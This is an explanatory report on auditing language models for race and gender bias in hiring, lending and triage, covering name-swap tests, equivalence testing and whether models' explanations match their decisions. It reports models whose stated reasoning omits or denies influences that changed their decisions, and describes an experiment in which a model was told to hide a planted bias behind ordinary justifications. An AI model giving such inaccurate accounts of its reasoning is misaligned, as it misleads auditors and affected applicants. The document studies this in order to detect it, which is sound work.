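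Christian and Mazor's main analyses use log odds, so their averages don't show how many decisions were reversed. A tester can measure this directly as the share of files for which the model's decision differs from its blinded decision, and should compare that share with random variation. When Young and Matthews removed the name and gender but kept the age, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its urgency rating for 12.9 percent of patients. The model also gave different ratings to 11.9 percent of the fully blinded pairs, so random variation could account for most of the changes.

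### Newer models may be better at acting ignorant

Qwen2.5-7B dates from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, so neither is close to the leading models of late 2026. Evidence from newer models is mixed. In Li and colleagues' forecasting study, the three models trained for extended reasoning, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, benefited more than the other six models from outcomes they were supposed to ignore.

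*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results for proprietary models. The researchers had models play characters who lacked some piece of information. For example, one character overhears someone say in Spanish where a mirror is hidden, but doesn't understand Spanish. Most of the six proprietary models kept the character ignorant. The eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download, used the information the character lacked in most of their replies, even though most of these models could correctly identify what the character had perceived. For four of the models, success depended on incidental details such as the prompt's layout.

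Playing a character who doesn't know a fact is probably easier for a model than matching the judgments of one that never saw the attribute. A model can succeed at the role-play by leaving out that fact, but a model judging a résumé has to work out how the name has affected its assessment of everything else on the page.

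## Checking decisions against the model's stated reasoning

An employer who wants to know why a model rejected an applicant can ask it. Reading the answer is cheaper than submitting every application twice, and after an ignore instruction it may contain exactly what the employer hopes to find: "I did not consider race." But a model can write that sentence whether or not race affected its decision, so there are four possible combinations:

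| | Explanation cites race as a reason | Explanation doesn't cite race |
|---|---|---|
| **Race changes the decision** | Open influence | Unverbalized influence |
| **Race doesn't change the decision** | A stated reason that made no difference | What an ignore instruction asks for |

Someone who reads only the explanations can't tell the two cells on the right apart.

The statement "I did not consider race" implies that the same application would have received the same answer under another name. The model saw only one name when it wrote this, but a tester can submit the application repeatedly under both. Suppose it passes in 18 of 20 runs under a Black-coded name and in 8 of 20 under a White-coded name. The name affects the outcome, and the statement is false. If the application passes about equally often under both names, the statement may well be true for that application. A single run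 under each name isn't enough, because a borderline application can get different decisions by chance even when race played no part.

### Sixty-three changed decisions

Karvonen and Marks compared written justifications with decisions in their hiring experiment. For the settings in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had significant race or gender gaps, they searched the justifications for keywords by hand and had GPT-4o review them. They found no justification that mentioned race or gender with either method.

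Those justifications were short, and longer reasoning might have been more revealing. The researchers therefore looked at Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained to reason at length before answering, in a setting where it favored Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 percentage points. Its decisions on 63 résumés flipped when the demographic signal changed, but its stated reasoning on those résumés never included race or gender as a factor.

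Zero out of 63 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 percent. Some of the 63 decisions might have flipped on a rerun under the same name, but chance flips go in both directions and would not produce a 10-point gap. At least some of these decisions therefore depended on a signal absent from the stated reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model may need to write down the information it is using when a problem is hard enough to require step-by-step work, but that screening a résumé is easy enough for a model to decide without the written steps and then produce a plausible justification.

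All of these prompts contained an anti-bias instruction, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction kept race out of the explanations or the models would have left it out anyway.

### A search for influences that explanations leave out

Karvonen and Marks knew which attributes they were looking for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated pipeline that also proposes the attributes. They ran it on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions by seven models, all from 2025. For hiring, they used 1,336 résumés from Karvonen and Marks's dataset, and it worked as follows:

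1. The pipeline sorts the résumés into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 and proposes concepts that might sway a biased recruiter, such as gender or Spanish fluency. It never sees the decisions of the model under test.
2. Another model writes two versions of each résumé, one with more of the concept and one with less. A third model checks whether anything else changed. This check removed 167 of 257 hiring concepts. One was school prestige, because the rewrites had also turned a bachelor's degree into an associate degree.
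3. The model under test explains its decisions on the unaltered résumés. If more than 30 percent of these explanations cite a concept as a reason, the pipeline drops it, since the model is already open about it.
4. The model then judges the paired versions, beginning with 200 pairs and adding more in stages. A concept counts as significant if it passes McNemar's test with a cutoff made stricter to allow for the number of concepts.
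5. A detector, GPT-5-mini, reads both explanations for every discordant pair. The pipeline drops the concept if the explanations cite it in more than 30 percent of these pairs.

The concepts that remain after filtering have a significant effect on decisions but rarely appear among the stated reasons. For GPT-4.1, the pipeline started with 90 hiring concepts. It dropped 14 because they appeared in ordinary explanations, 45 because they appeared in explanations for discordant pairs, and 25 because they had no significant effect. The remaining six were all versions of gender or race.

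The quality check can also remove a protected attribute from the audit. One age concept failed the check because the rewrites changed the applicant's experience along with the apparent age, so the models were never tested on that version of the question.

### Effects of about 3 to 5 points in hiring

The table gives the largest uncited effect for each model. All the gender effects favored women, and all the race effects favored Black applicants.

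| Model | Gender (points) | Race (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | none reported | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | none reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | none reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | none reported | 3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.1 | 3.7 |

The attribute may still have had an effect where the result is "None reported". In many of these cases, the pipeline dropped the concept because the explanations cited it.

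Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because their strict tests suppress borderline findings. The tests probably do reduce the number of findings, but the reported sizes are more likely to be too large than too small, because effects exaggerated by chance were more likely to pass.

The 95 percent confidence intervals are wider than they need to be because their formula ignores the pairing of the files. This makes the results look worse than they are, since about a third of the 52 effects reported across the three tasks have intervals that include zero. McNemar's test is the better guide.

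A model's explanation can leave out an attribute that influenced its decision. In one admissions example, Gemini 2.5 Flash evaluated an applicant with perfect grades, an SAT score of 1130, a computer science club and a lawn care business. When the applicant was named Christopher, the model called the score a "significant hurdle" and rejected him. When the applicant was named Christina, it wrote that the score might not fully reflect her potential, praised her business, and admitted her. Each explanation is reasonable by itself, and neither gives gender as a reason. The difference within one pair could be due to chance, but over 1,290 applications the female versions had an admission rate 4.3 percentage points higher.

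These chance flips can make the 30 percent threshold flag a model that reports its use of race accurately. Suppose 10 percent of pairs are discordant and the gap is 3 points, so 6.5 percent of pairs favor one version and 3.5 percent favor the other. If chance flips are equally common in both directions, they could account for as many as 7 of every 10 discordant pairs. In that case, a model that cited race whenever it affected the decision, and only then, would cite it in just 30 percent of discordant pairs. With more noise, that share would fall below the threshold, and the pipeline would wrongly report that the model was concealing the influence of race.

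Some of the findings withstand this objection. In the loan task, Claude 4 Sonnet approved applicants from ethnic minorities 6 points more often, but it cited ethnicity in its explanations for only 1.7 percent of discordant pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues found that between 5 and 20 percent of pairs were discordant. Even at 20 percent, a 6-point gap means that ethnicity changed the decision in at least 30 percent of discordant pairs, far more than the 1.7 percent for which the model cited it.

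### Testing the detector

The results also depend on how accurately GPT-5-mini labels whether an explanation cites a concept. Two of the researchers labeled 100 explanations by hand, and GPT-5-mini's labels matched their consensus on 84. The kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67. The researchers' kappa with each other was 0.74, so the task is hard for people too. GPT-5-mini's errors were more often citations that the humans did not find, which would make the pipeline miss some hidden influences. It made 8 errors on the 79 explanations that the humans found clear and 7 on the other 21.

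Arcuschin and colleagues also tested whether the pipeline could detect planted disparities, which are biases that testers insert on purpose to check an audit. The researchers told Gemma 3 27B, acting as a loan officer, to approve or reject applicants according to one of 20 concepts, and they tested each concept in both directions. In the secret version, they told the model never to mention the concept and to justify its decisions with standard financial factors. In the overt version, they told it to cite the concept.

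The pipeline detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly identified the direction of each. It also correctly excluded all 40 overt biases. It missed the other six secret biases because the detector mistook related words in ordinary financial reasoning for citations of the bias.

The 85 percent detection rate applies to strong hidden rules, since an order to "always approve" one kind of applicant is much cruder than a slight preference for some names. The researchers' own calculation is more useful for weaker effects. With 1,600 pairs, 20 percent of them discordant, and a typical cutoff, the pipeline has an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4.6-point effect. It could easily miss a 3-point preference.

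### Mentioning race is neither using it nor ignoring it

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentions applicants' demographics far more often than the other six models. For one version of race in the admissions task, it cited race in 67.5 percent of its ordinary explanations, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In one explanation, it inferred from the name Shanice that the applicant probably belonged to an underrepresented minority and counted this in her favor because it "adds diversity value". In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and then called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting".

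Grok's explanations don't establish that it used race in admissions or ignored it in lending. The model might have admitted Shanice under any name, and background might have affected a loan decision despite the disclaimer. Arcuschin and colleagues write that the underlying biases still exist in Grok. But the effect of this version of race on Grok's admissions decisions is unknown, because the pipeline dropped the concept before testing any pairs. It did so because the concept appeared so often in Grok's explanations.

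Grok's explanations are also incomplete. In hiring, Black-sounding names raised its pass rate by about 3 percentage points, but its explanations mentioned them too rarely to cross the threshold. In loan decisions, it had an uncited 2.1-point preference for women.

A model's explanation can also rely on a proxy for a protected attribute. QwQ-32B passed applicants 4 points more often when their résumés mentioned fluent Spanish, although the job didn't require it. In one case, it praised the applicant's bilingualism as useful for global outreach, which sounds like a judgment about skills. To test whether the preference was about language skills, the researchers tried four languages on four other models, with 200 pairs each. Spanish raised pass rates by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German changed them by −2.5 to +2 points. Mandarin had a large effect on only one model. The samples are small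 and the results aren't corrected for multiple tests, but they suggest that the preference is partly about ethnicity or culture and not only about knowing a second language.

### Evidence that explanations track influence

Explanations are useful, since many of the strongest influences in the hiring task were stated in them. Moving an applicant's address from a distant country to the job's city raised the pass rate by 20 points, and a stated willingness to learn raised it by 18. Both factors appeared in the explanations for every discordant pair.

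A recruiter would normally be comfortable giving any of these reasons. Whether a model cites a factor also depends on the task. Good English raised pass rates in hiring by 21.5 points, and 79 percent of explanations cited it. In loan decisions, it raised Gemma 3 12B's approval rate by 3.5 points, and explanations cited it for 1 percent of discordant pairs.

Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to solve the problem. Arcuschin and colleagues describe an experiment by Chua and Evans in which reasoning models acknowledged artificial hints, such as a professor's suggested answer, 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for other models. To see whether loan decisions showed the same advantage, Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with a model that had the same base but no reasoning training. In each model, three factors influenced decisions without being cited in its reasoning.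 The comparison covers only one pair of models on one task, but it gives no sign that the advantage extends from artificial hints to names and backgrounds.

When a model's reasoning doesn't mention a factor, that can mean the factor didn't influence its decision. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment on moral choices in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked five models which of two groups of people to save, for example 8 men or 9 women. They then added a cue in favor of one group, such as a claim that people in a survey preferred saving men, and repeated the test with the cue reversed. Another model classified the written reasoning by whether it followed the cue, dismissed it, argued against it or never mentioned it.

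One kind of cue was a set of three worked examples that all favored the same group. These examples usually had a large effect on the choice when the model's stated reasoning followed them, but their median effect was zero when the reasoning did not mention them. The pattern was similar for all the cues together, although some unmentioned cues still strongly affected particular choices.

This is evidence that explanations carry information, but a median of zero doesn't rule out effects of the size found in hiring. In Arcuschin and colleagues' tests, at least 80 percent of pairs got the same decision under both versions, so the median change was also zero, even though names moved the average by several points. A survey result is also easier to notice and write about than a first name.

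Blandfort and colleagues also asked models, after they had chosen, whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them and whether it had worked. They focused especially on backfires, where a cue significantly shifted choices in the wrong direction. In 78 percent of backfire trials, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. Denial rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 usually denied the influence, while DeepSeek V3.2, which rarely backfired, admitted it in 92 percent of its backfires on the rescue task.

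The 78 percent may include many true statements, so it isn't a rate of false ones. In one condition, GPT-5.2 chose to save older people 42 percent of the time without a cue and 26 percent of the time after the user expressed a preference for saving them. The cue may therefore have changed as few as 16 choices in 100, and in the other 84, "it didn't affect my choice" would be true. The denials are unreliable evidence of whether the cue changed a choice, because the model gives the same answer either way.

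### Asking the model what would have changed its decision

After a screening model rejects an applicant, testers can instead ask it which changes to the résumé would have produced a "yes". An answer such as "two more years of network administration" is a self-generated counterfactual explanation. Unlike a general statement about reasons, it specifies an edit that testers can make to see whether the decision changes.

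The check has to take place in a new conversation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) points out that a model's original answer can bias the new one if both are in the same context. It also found that models can't reliably identify the smallest change that would alter a decision. According to Arcuschin and colleagues' summary, the models change either too much or too little.

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested several families of models and found that some had trouble producing counterfactual explanations at all. When the models did produce one, their later predictions often disagreed with it.

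Larger models are better at editing a text so that their own judgment of it reverses. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another, then edited each text to reverse the judgment. Each doubling in size increased the share of successful edits by about 12 percentage points.

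The wording of the request also affected the edits. When Kalyvas and colleagues asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits were smaller and closer to the passages that human readers had marked as important, but less likely to reverse the model's judgment. As explanations, they looked better but described the model's behavior less accurately.

None of these experiments asked about applicants' names, and they measured a different skill from the one a model needs to say accurately, "I did not consider race." Changing "terrible" to "great" in a film review has a strong, predictable effect, whereas changing an applicant's name changes few decisions. If it changed 10 percent of them, a model that always predicted "same decision" would be right about 90 percent of the time without identifying any affected applicant. Deployers can more simply submit the application with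 the changed name than ask the model to predict the result.

### What the instruction does to decisions and explanations

An instruction to ignore a protected attribute might change a model's decisions, its explanations or both. The evidence on decisions is mixed. Some instructions shrink the gap between groups, while others leave it unchanged or move decisions further from those the model makes without seeing the attribute. There is much less evidence on explanations, and none of the studies described here measured both decisions and explanations, with and without such an instruction, on the same applications.

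Arcuschin and colleagues used an admissions prompt that told models to consider all relevant factors and contained no instruction to ignore anything. Six of the seven models still had race or gender effects that their explanations didn't mention, so models can leave a protected attribute out of their explanations without an ignore instruction. The planted biases show that a prompt can also keep an attribute out of explanations while it still drives decisions. That prompt explicitly ordered concealment, which an ignore instruction does not, but a model could respond to "do not consider race" by no longer writing about race and changing little else.

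A made-up result shows what a tester would need to record. The model judges 1,000 pairs with and without the instruction, and the tester sorts the explanations for the discordant pairs into three groups:

| | Discordant pairs | Cite race as a reason | Deny considering race | Don't mention race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the instruction** | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| **With the instruction** | 95 | 2 | 50 | 43 |

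A manager who read the explanations would see the number of cases citing race as a reason fall from 20 to 2, but the number of applications whose outcome changed with the name fell only from 100 to 95.

Denials that race was a factor should be reported in a separate column. Arcuschin and colleagues count an explanation as citing a concept even if it dismisses the concept as "not a factor," although they also describe the filter as overreacting to Grok's disclaimers. Under that definition, explanations cite race in 20 percent of discordant pairs without the instruction and in 55 percent with it. The pipeline would report race as a hidden influence before the deployer added the instruction but not afterward, because the model's explanations had started to include denials that race was a factor.

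## Running a counterfactual test strong enough to show compliance

Race can change a model's decisions even when the model generates text denying that it considered race, so a deployer has to test the decisions themselves to show that the model follows an instruction to ignore race. The usual evidence is a name-substitution audit that found no significant gap. This isn't enough, because an audit that is too small can miss a real gap.

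In the made-up audit, with the instruction in the prompt, 37 of 1,000 applications passed only under the White name and 53 only under the Black name. The gap of 1.6 points was not significant, but its 90 percent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 3.2 points in favor of the Black names, so the true gap could plausibly be 3 points. A tester who wanted a nonsignificant result could make one more likely by testing fewer applications.

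An equivalence test removes that incentive. The tester starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as some margin, and drops the assumption only if the data rule it out. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend this method for fairness audits because it makes the firm prove that it complies. They took it from drug regulation, where companies use it to show that two products are equivalent. For a name swap, it works as follows:

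1. Before collecting data, the tester sets a margin, such as 1 percentage point.
2. The tester submits the matched pairs and calculates the gap and its standard error.
3. Two one-sided tests, each at the 5 percent level, check whether the gap is above −1 point and whether it is below +1 point. Both succeed when the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −1 and +1.

Suppose that out of 5,000 pairs, 130 pass only under the White name and 120 only under the Black name. The gap is 0.2 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.3 to +0.7. The model passes with a margin of 1 point but not with a margin of half a point. The second result doesn't show that the gap is larger than half a point, so Huang and Hooker use three verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information.

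A statistically significant gap can still be small enough to pass the test. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o-mini favored Black names by a significant 0.61 points, but the 90 percent interval calculated from their counts runs only from about 0.4 to 0.8 points.

### The margin decides the verdict

A selective employer needs a margin tighter than 1 point, because the same gap is a larger share of a low selection rate. US enforcement agencies use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. If 50 percent of one group pass and 49 percent of the other, the ratio is 98 percent. If 5 percent of one group pass and 4 percent of the other, the gap is still 1 point, but the ratio is 80 percent, right at the threshold.

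*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) shows how much the choice of margin can affect the result. It compares GPT-4.1's responses to nine contrasts, including gender and elite education, with the same dated version's responses a year later. Five of the nine contrasts passed as unchanged with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, but none passed with a margin of 0.10. For some contrasts, the sample was too small for a margin that tight.

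Testers should therefore publish the margin before they see the results. This is rare even where claims of equivalence are routine. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiring audit from the staffing company ManpowerGroup that labels each result PASS, INVESTIGATE or FAIL. The audit reports results under both a strict research threshold and a looser one for executives and lawyers. The looser threshold is openly labeled, but a reader who sees only a PASS needs to know which threshold produced it.

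### How many pairs the test needs

The required sample depends on the margin *m* and on the share of discordant pairs *d*. If the true gap is zero, the standard error of the measured gap is √(*d*/*n*), and the number of independent pairs needed for an 80 percent chance of passing is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *d* / *m*².

The 1.645 comes from testing each side at the 5 percent level. The 1.282 allows each of the two tests a 10 percent chance of failing, so both succeed 80 percent of the time. With 5 percent discordant pairs and a margin of 1 point, this gives

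8.57 × 0.05 / 0.01² ≈ 4,300 pairs.

Halving the margin quadruples the required sample size, to about 17,100. Gao and colleagues found discordant pairs in 2 to 15 percent of applications, depending on the model, so the table covers that range.

| Discordant pairs | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point | Margin of half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 430 | 1,700 | 6,900 |
| 5% | 1,100 | 4,300 | 17,100 |
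| 10% | 2,100 | 8,600 | 34,300 |
| 15% | 3,200 | 12,800 | 51,400 |

Singh's planning tables use 0.842 instead of 1.282, which would reduce the required sample size from 4,300 to about 3,100. But with 0.842, each one-sided test has an 80 percent chance of success, so the chance that both succeed is only about 60 percent.

These figures are also optimistic because they assume the true gap is exactly zero. If the model favors one group by half a point, the test has to distinguish that gap from the 1-point margin, which takes about 12,400 pairs instead of 4,300. The number of pairs needed grows without limit as the true gap approaches the margin.

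The requests can be cheap. In *AgentFairBench*, a test of hiring, lending and medical triage decisions, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) put the cost of 1,080 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 at about $2.20. At that rate, the 8,600 requests for 4,300 pairs would cost less than $20, though long résumés or a model that reasons at length would cost more. Finding 4,300 different résumés is harder than paying for the requests.

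### Ten pairs from one résumé are not ten résumés

A tester with only 430 résumés could put ten pairs of names on each to get 4,300 pairs, but those pairs would not be independent. The name may decide the outcome in several of a résumé's ten pairs if the résumé is close to the cutoff, and probably in none if it is far above. The direction of the name's effect can also depend on the document. In Popov's grading experiment, the name Chen lowered the mark for one text and raised it for another, and 152 marks for each combination couldn't show how the name would affect the mark for a fifth text.

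Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two pairs built from the same résumé, where each result is +1, 0 or −1 depending on which name, if either, did better. If each résumé supplies *k* pairs, then *n* pairs carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten pairs per résumé and a correlation of 0.2, the 4,300 pairs are worth about 1,500. If all ten pairs always gave the same result, they would be worth 430.

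The calculation has to reflect this. A tester can resample whole résumés when estimating the confidence interval, as Gao and colleagues did with job postings. Morla and colleagues treated all the versions of one profile as a single unit and shuffled the name labels only within it. Names need similar care, because a study with five names per group has a sample of only five names per group, however often it reuses them.

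### Controls that a large sample can't replace

Even with enough résumés, the test's setup can create a gap or hide one. The test needs to repeat comparisons with the same name, rotate the candidates' positions, allow ties and include a deliberately planted disparity. The effect being tested must also be present before the model is given the instruction.

**Same-name repeats** measure random variation, which remains even at temperature zero. The tester should submit each application at least twice under one name and subtract the share of decisions that change between those runs from the share that change across names. If 5.0 percent of decisions change with the name and 4.6 percent change on a same-name rerun, names account for roughly 0.4 points. The tester can then set a margin for this excess as well as for the group gap.

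The spread in scores across names has to be compared with the spread that noise alone would produce across the same number of runs. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues divided the gap between the highest and lowest scores across six names by the typical difference between two identical runs, and took the ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial disparity. But for normally distributed noise, the gap between the highest and lowest of six values is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so nearly all of the apparent disparity came from the method.

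A striking example is also hard to interpret without repeated runs. Roy and colleagues found no significant effect of Indian surnames associated with protected castes, yet GPT-OSS-120B gave the same IT résumé a score of 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out such cases afterward from a large number of scores, and some differences in the opposite direction were just as large. Running those two versions repeatedly would show whether the surname or chance produced the 23-point difference.

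**Rotating positions** so that each group appears equally often in each one is necessary whenever a model sees several applicants together. A tester can't simply correct for a known position preference, because its direction varies. Roy and colleagues found that the strongest of four résumés was most likely to win when it came last, while the models in other audits favored whoever came first.

**Permission to tie** affects the result when applicants are equally qualified. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested nine open-weight models on 620 versions of 20 Australian résumés. The versions had the same qualifications and declared language, but differed in a short section on community activities and interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. When ties were forbidden, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. They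 also selected minority candidates at 0.39 times the rate for Anglo candidates, far below the four-fifths threshold and equivalent to about 28 wins to 72 in a two-way choice. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models tied at least 94 percent of the pairs, and the apparent disadvantage disappeared.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious. It was a badly misleading measure of how differently the models rated the candidates, because when they scored résumés one at a time, any common effect of ethnic background was below 0.13 points out of 100. But position alone can't produce a lopsided ratio if each résumé appears first equally often, so something in the texts probably broke the ties. It may not have been ethnicity, because the sections described different activities. An employer whose software forces a choice between near-identical applicants would still get lopsided results. The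 tester should handle ties as the employer does, and report how often the model would have tied if allowed.

A planted disparity tests whether the audit can find a known bias. The disparity should be about as large as the margin, because an audit that detects an enormous bias may still miss a gap of 1 point. The opposite check is to run the audit on a comparison with no demographic difference. In Yashwant and colleagues' example audit, one of the borderline findings was for the neutral baseline, which suggests the metric was picking up something other than bias.

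**Measuring the attribute's effect without the instruction** is the most important control in a compliance test. If a model shows no gap under the ordinary prompt, it will probably show none when told to ignore the attribute, whether or not it follows the instruction.

| | With the instruction, the gap is within the margin | With the instruction, the test can't show that |
|---|---|---|
| **Without it, the gap is clearly larger than the margin** | Evidence that the instruction works | The instruction fell short, or the sample is too small |
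| **Without it, there is no clear gap** | The gap is small, but the instruction may have done nothing | No conclusion about the instruction |

A result in the lower left cell can satisfy an employer who only wants a small gap, but it isn't enough to show that the model follows the instruction.

The applications must also be close enough calls that changing the protected attribute could change the decision. Claude Haiku approved 94 percent of the loan profiles that Morla and colleagues designed to be borderline, while Llama 3.1 8B approved 56 percent. Most of Chen and Xiao's models shortlisted every candidate, so that part of their test couldn't have found a disparity.

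### Lukk's charitable-aid audit

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) is the most thorough recent use of equivalence tests in a name-swap audit, and it began as a check on someone else's result. Lukk gave 14 models 600 fictitious requests for help with medical bills, rent or education costs, with names that signaled the requester's race and gender. The models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, or divided $10,000 among them.

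In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also scored slightly higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions below White claimants, and being Black had no detectable effect. The same models favored Asian claimants in one format and penalized them in the other, though both effects were tiny. When the models divided the money, people whose hardship had an outside cause received $469 more on average than people who had caused their own hardship.

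The division of money also depended on how obvious the comparison was. When the requests were identical except for the names, nearly all the models gave everyone the same amount, perhaps because they detected a test. When the requests also described different situations, equal splits became rare and the average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121.

### Five current models in hiring, lending and triage

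Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal between ratings and rankings also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. For each field, they took 12 profiles without names from Morla and colleagues' public collection and combined every profile with each of the 40 names from Lukk's study. The five models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model rated every profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked profiles in sets of four. The study used 40,726 requests, including follow-up tests.

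The 36 planned contrasts compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women with men, in each field and format. None was significant after correction for multiple testing.

That result alone would have the weakness described above, but Vohra and Ravikiran also ran equivalence tests for hiring, with margins set at the sizes of the two effects Lukk had published. The table shows the results for Black names compared with White ones, where a positive gap favors Black names. The bound is the largest gap inside the 90 percent interval.

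| Hiring test | Estimated gap | Bound | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | +0.047 points | 0.084 | 0.090 | Within the margin |
| Rankings, original sample | +0.03 positions | 0.174 | 0.067 | Inconclusive |
| Rankings, enlarged sample | +0.008 positions | 0.052 | 0.067 | Within the margin |

The researchers disclose that they collected the extra rankings after finding the original sample inconclusive. They did not enlarge the samples for the other two fields, lending and triage. The smallest ranking gap the study could reliably detect was 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, or about 2 and 3.5 times the margin. In both fields, the study could have missed a penalty as large as the one Lukk reported.

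A small real preference for Black names seems more likely than none, even though none of the 36 rating tests was significant after correction. Before correction, the hiring advantage for Black names has a 95 percent interval of 0.002 to 0.092 points, which excludes zero. The lending advantage was almost identical, at 0.045 points, and its interval excludes zero more clearly. Chance would produce about two such results in 36 tests, so the correction is reasonable. But both results favor Black names and come from the same format, and four of the five models leaned that way in hiring. When the researchers turned on reasoning for two of the models, in a rerun they describe as exploratory, the average hiring advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points.

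The margins also limit what an employer can conclude from the tests. They are based on Lukk's findings, not on the largest gap applicants would accept, so the tests can show only that the hiring effects are smaller than those Lukk found.

The yes-or-no decisions are more useful for that purpose. The models shortlisted 56 percent of applicants, and the callback gap between Black and White names was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to +0.2. This result would easily pass a test with a margin of 1 point. But all of these decisions concern just 12 hiring profiles. Each race accounts for only about 600 decisions, so such a narrow interval suggests that the answers hardly ever changed with the name. Either the models ignore names, or few of the 12 profiles were close enough to the cutoff for a name to matter.

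### What the study's own controls found

To check the sensitivity of their method, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of four sizes in the triage rankings:

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates track the sizes of the planted disparities, but the method reliably distinguished only the two larger disparities from zero, and both are several times larger than the effects in dispute. The equivalence tests are therefore the better evidence. Planting a disparity also can't establish whether the models detected what the names were meant to signal, and the researchers did not measure this.

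An applicant's position in the set had a larger estimated effect on the rankings than any name. The first applicant gained 0.11 places (0.094 standard deviations), while the largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. This doesn't quite establish Vohra and Ravikiran's conclusion that the audit's construction matters more than demographic bias because, as they acknowledge, the confidence interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero.

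The researchers' clearest evidence that an audit can create a gap came from their own mistake. To test whether wording matters, they reran some hiring ratings with paraphrased instructions. One paraphrase seemed to produce a penalty of 0.32 points for Black names, but the schedule had accidentally assigned those names to weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, while the ones assigned White names averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the penalty shrank to 0.01. Testers should check that names and applications are balanced in every subset they analyze, not just in the full sample.

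None of the prompts contained an ignore instruction. If a tester added one and found no gap, the result would fall in the lower left cell of the earlier table, because these models already had almost no gap without it. To test compliance, the tester would need a task on which the same models respond to names.

### Why other audits find gaps

Several audits have found larger effects. Gao and colleagues found gaps of up to 3 points in newer models, Arcuschin and colleagues found hiring effects of about 3 to 5 points, and Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 points after adding company details. The effects differ mainly in size and mostly run in the same direction. Vohra and Ravikiran found a small rating advantage for Black names, and White men did worst in Castleman and colleagues' forced choices. Morla and colleagues found significant differences between groups in four of their hiring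 tests, and White men's names had the lowest average in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

Sample size can't explain Vohra and Ravikiran's null result, because their yes-or-no test would have detected a 3-point gap on its 12 profiles. The choice of profiles could matter, though. Arcuschin and colleagues used 1,336 résumés and Gao and colleagues used 24,024 fictitious applicants, so both had many more chances to include people near the cutoff. Morla and colleagues also found no significant effect on the 12 public hiring profiles. Their four significant results appeared only after they added 12 more profiles, although the larger sample also made small effects easier to detect.

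The prompt is another likely cause. Vohra and Ravikiran used instructions of three to five sentences that didn't describe an employer, and Karvonen and Marks's race gaps were also small until they added a company description. Karvonen and Marks tested older models, though, so newer models may be less sensitive to names. Gao and colleagues' results only partly fit that explanation. Some models from 2026 had almost no gap, but GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, favored Black names by 1.6 points.

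The tests also differ in how strongly they signal the protected attribute. In some of Castleman and colleagues' tests, the résumé listed an award from a professional association for a particular race or gender, which is much harder to miss than a name. Even when the models could decline to choose between equally qualified applicants, they picked White men in 14 percent of cases and people from the other groups in 24 percent on average. So allowing ties doesn't remove every gap. It removed the one in *Beyond the Name* because most of those models then called nearly everything a tie.

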